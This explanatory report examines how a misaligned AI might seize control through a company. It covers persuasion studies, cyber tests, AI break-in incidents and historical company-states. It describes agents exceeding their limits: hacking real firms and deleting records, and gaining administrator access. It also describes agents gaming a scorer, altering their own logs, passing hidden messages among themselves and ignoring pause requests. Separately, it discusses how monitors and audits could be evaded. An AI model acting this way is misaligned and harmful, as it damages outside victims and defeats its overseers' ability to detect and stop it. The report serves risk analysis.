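Governments often call their efforts to reduce this dependence digital sovereignty. They worry mainly about an order from Washington, not about an AI. When Milward assured the British MPs that cutting off an ally would make no economic sense, the committee's chair replied that the United States had been threatening to invade Greenland. Another member, Charlie Maynard, said Microsoft would obey if the American government insisted.

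Governments have gone furthest in replacing email and office software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in October 2025. By December it had replaced Microsoft's office programs at nearly 80% of its workplaces outside the tax administration. Many of the remaining workplaces used specialist programs that depend on Word or Excel. Austria's armed forces switched about 16,000 computers to LibreOffice, a free office package. India moved about 1.2 million government email accounts to a platform from the Indian company Zoho. In January 2026 France announced that its civil servants would use a state-built video-calling service, Visio, instead of Teams and Zoom by 2027.

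Cloud computing is harder to replace. European providers had only about 15% of Europe's cloud market in 2025. In October of that year the European Commission opened a tender worth up to €180 million over six years for cloud services that meet its new sovereignty criteria. Microsoft alone has announced that it will invest an additional £23 billion or so in Britain, according to Milward.

American companies have responded by trying to reassure European customers. In January 2026, Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany with European management. Microsoft offers to go to court in the United States on behalf of government customers. It also sells Azure Local, a version of its cloud that can run some kinds of work on a customer's premises while temporarily disconnected from Microsoft.

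Alternatives for payments and satellites are years away. The European Central Bank aims to issue a digital euro, a public means of electronic payment, in 2029 if lawmakers approve it in time. The EU's planned satellite network, IRIS², is to have about 290 satellites and start full service around 2030, while Starlink already has thousands.

Israel relied on contracts instead. In 2021 it chose Amazon and Google for its main government cloud, and both agreed to build data centers in the country. Their contracts reportedly make it hard for them to cancel service. According to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, Israel feared that foreign police could obtain its data, so it also asked the companies to use a secret code as part of an arrangement to get around foreign legal orders. But data centers in Israel still run American software, and the Israel Democracy Institute warns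 that the authority to switch such systems off remains in California.

Some of these measures would protect against a cut-off by a misaligned AI as well as one ordered by Washington. A hospital that keeps its own copies, holds its own encryption keys and can run its software without the provider's help is safer no matter who orders the cut-off. Promises to go to court would offer much less protection, because an AI that has decided to seize power has little reason to honor a contract. Moving everyone to a single national provider would create a new hub for an AI to capture.

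So far, the measures that work against both have mainly covered the applications people use directly. A ministry that uses LibreOffice on Windows, for example, still installs updates signed by Microsoft.

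## Experiments on changing opinion through feeds and chatbots

Cutting off a customer provokes resistance. A captured company that could change people's beliefs might instead win their consent to its growing power, or divide its opponents so deeply that no government acted against it. In some of the scenarios above, news channels and slanted social media are used for this. Researchers have tested two real tools that could be used the same way: social network feeds that rank posts, and chatbots that argue with one person at a time.

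### X's feed

In 2023 the social network X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In the algorithmic feed, the default, X's software added posts from other accounts and decided the order. This choice let Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the company's help. They paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

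The political effects appeared only among people who had used the chronological feed before, about 1,200 of the 4,965. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans care about, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favorably. An index of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations, a small amount.

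Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable change in which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party. The shift in opinions seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. The feed may therefore have pushed people further in a direction they already leaned.

Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed changed none of these attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to whom people followed. The algorithm showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed, and posts from news organizations 58% less often. People new to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and users keep seeing posts from accounts they follow after turning the algorithm off. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey did not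 measure, which could explain part of the asymmetry.

This helps to reconcile the result with a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. These users saw noticeably different political content and used the platforms less, but their attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not detectably change. The experiment only switched the algorithm off, which did not change opinions on X either, and participants had already had time to follow accounts the algorithm suggested. The platforms also differ, so nobody knows whether switching the algorithm on would have changed opinions on Facebook.

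Most of the effect of switching the algorithm on would already have occurred before an AI captured the platform, since 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed before the experiment began. The AI would have to change how the algorithm ranks posts. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment in which a browser extension moved hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in people's X feeds. This changed how people felt about the other party, so deliberate ranking can have an effect that X's ordinary algorithm did not.

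Outsiders might notice the change but mistake its cause. Gauthier and colleagues measured X's tilt by having several hundred users run software that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. But an earlier study found that the algorithm already favored right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. A tilt can arise without anyone intending it, so a company would have an innocent explanation for a tilt that its AI had introduced on purpose.

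### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot can answer a particular person's objections. In three experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it with an AI. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

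Hackenburg and colleagues report 76,977 participants, a total they got by adding up the three experiments. A person is counted once for each experiment they took part in, so the number of different people may be lower.

Talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. The table gives the effect of several ways of making a model more persuasive.

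| Method | Added persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points (27%) | Accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% in one version of GPT-4o |
| Having a second model pick the reply most likely to change the person's mind | 2.3 points in open models | Accurate claims fell by 2.2 points |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | 0.3 points, possibly chance | Accurate claims rose by 4.9 points |
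| Using ten times the training computation | 1.6 points | Accuracy rose with size when later training was the same |

Extra training made the chatbots up to 51% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. A captured company's data on its users may therefore be less useful for persuading them than one might expect, although it could still be useful for choosing whom to approach.

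The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at first. About 30% of the factual claims it produced were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average, but the inaccuracies don't seem to have made it more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation, true or false, was the best predictor of its persuasiveness. An AI that knew enough true facts for its side could perhaps persuade people just as well without lying, which would leave fact-checkers with few errors to find.

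Some of the change lasted. One month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

### Voters in three countries

A companion study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. After about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point preference scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points.

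A four-point shift on a scale usually doesn't change a person's vote. When Lin and colleagues asked how people would vote if the election were held that day, the pro-Harris chatbot raised her share by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his by 1.4. In Canada the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. Poilievre's gain dropped to 2.5 points when the chatbot had to avoid facts and evidence.

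The American chatbots also made their own candidate's supporters about two and a half points more likely to say they would vote. They did not detectably discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting.

David Rand, one of the senior researchers, cautioned that stated intentions are not votes (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A hidden attempt might work better because people would be less on guard, or worse because they would pay less attention.

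### Newer models against advertisements and experts

Experiments with newer models have mostly found larger advantages over human campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a short campaign video in favor of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and the video by 13.5. Some of the difference may come from time, since the video lasted at most a minute and the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words. Telling a model to rely on information did not always help, and it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13. A company would have to find out what works for its own model, but with millions of conversations a day it could do so quickly.

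Human experts were also less persuasive than the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with members of the public, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with their own transcripts and the AI's replies narrowed the gap but did not close it.

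The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

In September 2026 the team contacted participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations. The effect of a single conversation with the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

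A company facing an investigation might care more about what people do than what they think. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

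A chatbot could therefore be more useful for mobilizing a company's existing supporters than for converting its critics. Many popular services have devoted users, and if enough of them signed petitions and called their legislators, the legislators might hesitate to restrain the company. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and nobody has tested whether a chatbot could get people to strike, break the law or refuse an order on a company's behalf.

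### An estimate for a whole country

Suppose a platform company backs one candidate in a country where 50 million people vote. The 2.13-point rise in stated votes for Harris is a reasonable starting point, since it measures vote choice directly. The estimate also needs these assumptions:

- One voter in five discusses the election once with the company's chatbot, a month before voting. This share is a guess, because the experiments paid people to take part.
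- Voters respond as the American participants did, and they vote the way they say they will.
- 40% of the effect lasts until election day. This comes from the one-month follow-up in Britain, which measured opinions on policy.
- Turnout stays the same, and nobody passes their new opinion on to friends.
- The other side does nothing.

The candidate then gains 50 million × 0.20 × 0.0213 × 0.40, or about 85,000 votes, which is 0.17% of the total. If all of those votes came from the main rival, the gap between the two would change by about a third of a percentage point. The statistical uncertainty in the 2.13 points alone gives a range of 48,000 to 122,000 votes.

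| Change to the assumptions | Votes gained |
|---|---|
| None | 85,000 |
| Opponents reach the same voters with a chatbot as effective as the pro-Trump one | 29,000 |
| Conversations take place five to ten months earlier, and 15% of the effect lasts | 32,000 |
| Every voter has a conversation just before voting, and nothing fades | 1,065,000 |

The first three results would matter only in a very close election. The last would decide many elections, but only if the whole electorate talked politics with one company's chatbot just before voting. An effect as large as Poilievre's would more than triple every figure without an opponent, but would still fall well short of the near-universal consent an AI would need to rule without force.

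The estimate depends most on what opponents do. The second row assumes the two effects offset each other, so it subtracts the 1.41-point gain for Trump from the 2.13-point gain for Harris. The difference is within the margin of error, so two equally active sides could cancel each other out completely.

A company that supplies the AI to both sides could prevent this. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues note that developers could tilt such contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But the opposition might not need the company's model. In the 2025 experiments, extra training raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, enough to match a version of GPT-4o. A challenger would still lack an audience, however. Exposure to messages tends to vary much more than their persuasiveness, so the company's platform is more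 valuable in this contest than the quality of its arguments.

Opponents could also attack the chatbot's credibility. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found, in an experiment with 2,144 Americans, that ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. A company whose chatbot openly campaigned would invite accusations of bias. Tilting only a few answers would make the company harder to accuse, but would probably also change fewer votes.

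### Steering people for years

These experiments measured the effects of a single conversation or a few weeks of a different feed. A captured company could make small changes for years, and the effects might add up. If people had one conversation a month, each conversation added the same amount, and 40% of the accumulated effect survived each month, the total would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. The total would be higher if part of each effect faded more slowly, as the later follow-up suggests, and lower if people grew tired of the arguments or if those open to persuasion had already changed their minds.

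Nobody has measured which of these happens. *Talk2AI* (2026) comes closer than most because people discussed the same topic with the same model over four weeks. But the topics were climate change, math anxiety and health misinformation, and four weeks is a short period for studying political opinion.

A feed might build up influence more reliably than a chatbot. On X, people chose to follow activists the algorithm had shown them, and those accounts then kept supplying posts. An AI could use this by promoting a set of accounts for a few months and then restoring the normal ranking, so that a later auditor would find an ordinary algorithm. But over several years, news events, family, rival media and other platforms would also shape those users' beliefs, and a seven-week experiment can't separate out those effects.

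### Stronger persuaders and officials

These results are also hard to extend to an AI far more capable than any tested. The trend that Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 implies that a hundred times more training computation would add only about 3.2 points. The AI's advantage over debaters came from the amount of information it could deliver, and a person can read only a limited amount in 15 minutes. Both suggest that stronger models will gain less and less from ordinary written argument.

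A much stronger AI would have other methods, though. It could speak, appear on video, pose as several independent people, or spend months becoming somebody's trusted adviser. It might also arrange events for people to react to, such as a leak that discredits a critic. The trend comes from models arguing honestly labeled cases in text, so it can't be used to predict how well these other methods would work.

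Such an AI might have little need to persuade the public, because influencing a few dozen ministers, judges, regulators and their advisers might be enough to stop an investigation. None of these experiments tested people making official decisions. Officials usually know more about the issues than the average participant, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Officials also have careers that depend on the outcome and colleagues who check their reasoning.

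Officials increasingly use AI to summarize documents and draft advice. An AI doing this work could influence a decision by leaving something out, without making an argument that the official would notice and resist. An experiment on this would have to give officials realistic briefings over a long period, secretly alter some of them, and compare the decisions that followed.

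## Tests and incidents: can an AI gain control inside a company?

To use a company's reach, a misaligned AI would first have to gain control of the company, which it might do in three ways. It could take over the company's computer systems without permission. Managers could hand it more and more of their decisions. Or it could steer managers who still made the decisions but relied on what it told them. The closest evidence on steering comes from the persuasion experiments, none of which tested executives. There is much better evidence on break-ins and delegated work, most of it from 2026.

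### A simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds imitation company networks to see how far an AI can get into them without human help. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which follows many good security practices and has no planted way in. Two OpenAI models still took it over in every run they completed, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026). The times and costs in the table come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

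| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so the cost would hardly stop an AI from trying many times.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models had several advantages. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The head start matters less for an AI that a company already uses, because that AI begins with accounts and permissions an outsider would have to steal. The missing security team matters more, because alert staff would have had many chances over 15 hours to notice the intruder and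 disconnect it.

Results on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI nevertheless rates both Astra models "Critical", its highest level of cyber capability. It reserves that level for models that can develop working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

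### Break-ins at real companies

AI models have also broken into real organizations without being asked to. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems during security tests. Each model had to retrieve a piece of data from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

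In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the name of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts but stopped once it worked out that the accounts were real. It may have stopped by chance, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points.

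Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it blamed the models too. It found that they were reckless, meaning willing to do harm to finish a task, and that they had interpreted signs of a real network in whatever way let them continue. But they did not hide their actions, work with other copies or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. The incidents are therefore good evidence that an AI may attack a company it should not attack, but weak evidence that it would try to keep control of one.

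Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of behavior this serious. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic questions how well such simulations predict real-world behavior. It also searched 481 million records of model activity and found no other incident as severe.

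Other testers and developers have had similar incidents. In a separate British test, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems ("An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing", CNN, August 2026). Google also confirmed break-ins by its AI, which hacked three companies according to "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI" (The Indian Express, September 2026).

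Nearly all these victims were outsiders. An AI inside a software company could also attack customers through the programs they install. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Ten weeks inside OpenAI

The closest known case of AI agents gaining a foothold inside a major AI company was at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May 2026, agents meant to be kept apart during training began leaving messages for one another, and some reached the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs accidentally erased the messages, but by July 8, agents stuck on very difficult security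 exercises had set up a new way to exchange them.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages, and how 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. Between July 13 and July 19, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI investigated only after an alarm on July 19, almost ten weeks after the first message.

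The agents were trying to get a passing grade. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every exercise. They then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept the cheating, and some tried to alter the logs of their own actions. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the checks they anticipated, so this effort gained them nothing.

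Even so, some of the agents' behavior fits the power-seeking argument Bales describes. Some stopped working on their own exercises and collected access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Unlike the Claude models, they also concealed their work, though more from the scorer than from OpenAI's managers. An AI can evidently do a lot of damage inside a company while pursuing a goal as minor as a test score.

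OpenAI was still far from being captured. The agents did not make its business decisions, and OpenAI reports that customer data and products were unaffected. The agents often got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause. Once managers understood what had happened, they stopped the exercises, isolated the model and delayed other training.

### From a break-in to a lasting hold

To keep control inside a company, an AI would have to withstand changed passwords, rebuilt servers and new staff. The agents at OpenAI partly did this, since a new group recreated the message exchange within days of its loss. The same model, given the same impossible exercises, behaved the same way again, so no copy had to survive the cleanup. But the agents depended on OpenAI continuing to run those exercises. To remain after the exercises ended, they would have needed computing power they could use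 without anyone noticing.

METR had examined this possibility a few months earlier in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The report assessed the risk of "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without the company's authorization. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the agents of that time could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very robust. METR's report did not cover indirect ways of undermining human control, so it is little help in judging whether an AI could steer a company through its advice.

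Monitoring systems caught more than 80% of forbidden behavior in the artificial scenarios that METR considered. If a monitor had an independent 80% chance of catching each forbidden act, an AI would get through five of them unnoticed only about once in 3,000 attempts, and control that required hundreds of such acts would be almost impossible to hide. But the chances are not independent in practice, because a monitor that misses one kind of act will probably miss it again. Detection is also useless if nobody responds, as happened at OpenAI after a team saw the warning signs in May.

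### Access that companies grant

An AI doesn't have to break into systems that its employer has already opened to it. Such access can be dangerous even when the AI has no bad intentions. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea ("FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...", The Record, November 2026). According to Futurism (November 2026), Binance's own investigation found that the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

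The tool belonged to Binance, which the security executive Ori Segal considered the only new element of the theft. "Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says" (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026) reports his view that every other step could have been done without AI. Whoever controls an AI tool that can act for a company can use that ability, and a misaligned tool could use it without being hijacked. The thieves took money but did not gain control of Binance, which its managers kept. A theft of that size is impossible to hide, so an AI trying to remain in place would have to take much less or make its spending look like ordinary business.

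AI models at frontier developers have broad access to the companies' systems. When OpenAI lets its staff use a new model, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls this step a major change in risk, according to a detailed summary in the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Before giving staff access, OpenAI tests whether the model tends to evade security limits. Afterward, it monitors everything the model does, watching especially for confidential data leaving the company.

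### How much work AI does

AI now writes most of the leading developers' code. Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic because Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development work. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Dario Amodei regards this as ordinary business. That attitude is understandable in a competitive industry, and it means an AI doesn't have to trick anyone for its role to keep growing.

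Outsiders can't easily check how far this has gone. METR got unusually broad access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

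Developers are also handing some of the checking to their models. To search for further break-ins, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million records that a simpler scan had flagged, too many for human staff to read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of the dangers from its models, includes Claude's review of the report itself. People still make the final judgments, but they might never see the evidence they need if the reviewing model shares a flaw with the models under review.

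Outside the AI companies, the best measure of how much paid work AI could take over is the Remote Labor Index. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a best score of 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

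At 41.3%, an AI still fails on more than half of the projects. In each project, a client has already decided what to order and judges the result. A manager has to decide which projects are worth doing, and may not learn for years whether the decision was right. Rapid progress on the index is a reason to expect companies to delegate much more work to AI, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could already manage a company.

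### Agents that run a business

A few tests put an AI in charge of a business, usually a tiny one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models order stock and set prices for a simulated vending machine over many months. The best models usually made a profit, but every model failed in some runs, for instance because it misread a delivery date and never recovered. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and lost money.

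Those models are now well over a year old and far behind current ones. More recent problems have involved misconduct rather than carelessness. Anthropic reports that in a later business test, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical. An AI that tends to do this might earn more for its company, and managers might then give it more authority. It might also lead competition authorities to investigate the company, which would make it harder for the AI to hide its control.

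An AI could gain control of a company by getting good results, without any break-in, as happens in AI 2027. Suppose a company lets an AI set prices, then choose suppliers, then draft the budget. At each step, managers can compare its results with what people achieved before. But after a few years, the people who used to do the work have left, and a manager who rejects the AI's budget has nobody to write another. Trials with vending machines and office shops can't test this, because their owners can close them at any time and lose almost nothing.

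A realistic test would have to follow a large company for years and record how often managers overruled the AI and whether they still could when it mattered. Today's evidence covers isolated projects and small shops, along with research labs where people still set the direction.

### METR's judgment of the risk

METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives a best guess that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gives less weight to the company's safeguards and training methods, and calls the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

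Anthropic's own argument also relies on its models' limited ability. The first claim in its *Risk Report* is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, the skills they would need to do harm undetected. Anthropic considers severe, widespread and unknown misalignment very unlikely, but it rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in this way.

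Jurkovic and colleagues' review was light. They worked only from an internal version of Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. They also doubted that their methods would detect a higher risk. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this problem affects the whole field, which has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control. A model may do well on an alignment test because training taught it how to pass such tests.

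METR's judgment is evidence against the idea that an AI already secretly controls a large company. It is less reassuring about the future, because it depends on models being weak, and models are improving. Both Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger ones in November 2026.

### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

OpenAI has tried to make sure it can stop a model quickly, and its response to a smaller incident in September shows some improvement since July. On September 20 an agent in training sent a question to an outside chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it found the cause and added barriers.

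OpenAI also has a central system that can stop any model running on its research machines. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models stop too, so an AI that disabled it would also stop itself. OpenAI now stops work automatically when monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to get out.

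These measures would make a repeat of the July incident much harder. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the model, and in September most of the delay came before that decision. The system also covers only research, not the models that customers use. OpenAI could withdraw those too, and a government might order it to, but every business that relied on them would lose service at the same time.

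A halt also requires someone who suspects the AI and has the authority to act. After the alarm in July, OpenAI's managers had both the suspicion and the authority. Managers in a captured company would still have the authority, but the AI might be writing the reports they used to judge whether anything was wrong.

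## Armed force: company armies in history and attacks on data centers

If a government suspected that a misaligned AI had captured a company, it could send police or soldiers into the company's buildings. No large technology company now has the force to keep them out. Some trading companies once had armies and navies, and the strongest of them, the English East India Company, ruled much of India until 1858.

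### How a trading company came to rule India

The English crown chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia, and later charters gave it many state powers. The company could raise its own troops and make peace with non-Christian rulers from 1661, and it could mint money from 1677 (Srivastava 2022, *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*).

For most of its first 150 years, the company was too weak to conquer India. The Mughal emperor had hundreds of thousands of cavalry, while the company had a few guards at its trading posts. Its forces began to grow in the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India and the Mughal Empire was breaking up. In 1757 the company's commander in Bengal, Robert Clive, defeated the local ruler at Plassey after secretly winning over one of the ruler's generals, Mir Jafar. The company put Mir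 Jafar on the throne. Clive told the directors that this figurehead would hide the company's rule from other Europeans, who might otherwise refuse to recognize it. In 1765 the weakened emperor gave the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

The East India Company used taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more people for it to tax. By the early 19th century it had 250,000 troops, more than many countries had, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. Most were Indians under British officers.

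Even so, the company depended on Britain. Its monopoly of English trade with Asia existed only because of its charter, and the Crown lent it regiments in emergencies, usually at the company's expense. After war and corruption emptied the company's treasury, Parliament bailed it out in 1773 and supervised it more closely. A 1784 law placed its affairs in India under six government commissioners and forbade wars of conquest.

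These controls worked slowly. A letter to India and the reply took ten months, and the governor-general, Warren Hastings, kept fighting wars he had authorized himself. In 1782 Parliament called on the directors to dismiss him. They agreed, then changed their minds because they thought it too dangerous to replace him in the middle of a war. A company with an army in the field could thus defy its own government for a while without fighting it.

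In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the rebellion came close to ending British power in India. The next year, 85 years after the first bailout, Parliament transferred the company's territory and armies to the Crown. The company did not fight back. Its directors and shareholders lived under British law, and its officers were British subjects. Some of its European soldiers protested, but over not getting a new enlistment bonus.

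A misaligned AI might avoid some of these weaknesses, since robots loyal to it would not mutiny and it would have no shareholders to protect. But the company became a ruler only after 157 years of trading, with its government's permission and while the empire around it was collapsing. Its history does not suggest that a company could raise an army against the wishes of a strong state at home.

### Why states lent out the right to use force

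*Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) describes the East India Company as one of several "company-states", firms that had private shareholders and sought profit but could also wage war, tax people and run courts. Phillips and Sharman argue that rulers created them because no European government in the 17th century had the money or officials to send armies across oceans and control them there. A company could protect its own ships, let agents on the spot make decisions, and raise money from investors who would wait years for a return. The Dutch East India Company had the most powerful navy between the east coast of Africa and the Americas.

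Company-states declined once they had to govern large populations. For most of the 18th century, the Dutch company spent more on administration and war than it earned from trade, and by 1800 it was bankrupt. Governments also built professional civil services and could then run distant territories themselves. In the late 19th century, several European states chartered new companies to rule colonies, mostly in Africa. Some quickly went out of business, and the rest lost money.

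On this account, companies had armies where states wanted force but could not supply it. Modern states can send troops almost anywhere, but they are much weaker in advanced AI. If Cotra is right that police and armies will come to depend on a single developer's AI for defense, governments might again hand a company a job they can't do themselves. They would probably intend to buy a service and keep command, as they do now with satellites and cloud computing.

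Humans could still lose command of the AI because they respond too slowly, just as London lost control of Hastings. The copies of Agent-4 in AI 2027 think about 50 times as fast as people, so waiting a day for an official's answer would be like a person waiting seven weeks. In a battle between automated systems, officers might have to let the AI act first and report later. Eighteenth-century directors could at least read the letters when they arrived. Srivastava found in records of 16,740 company meetings that the directors themselves changed, at first describing their powers as a privilege granted by the Crown and, after the conquest of Bengal, as a right of their own.

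### The Wagner mutiny

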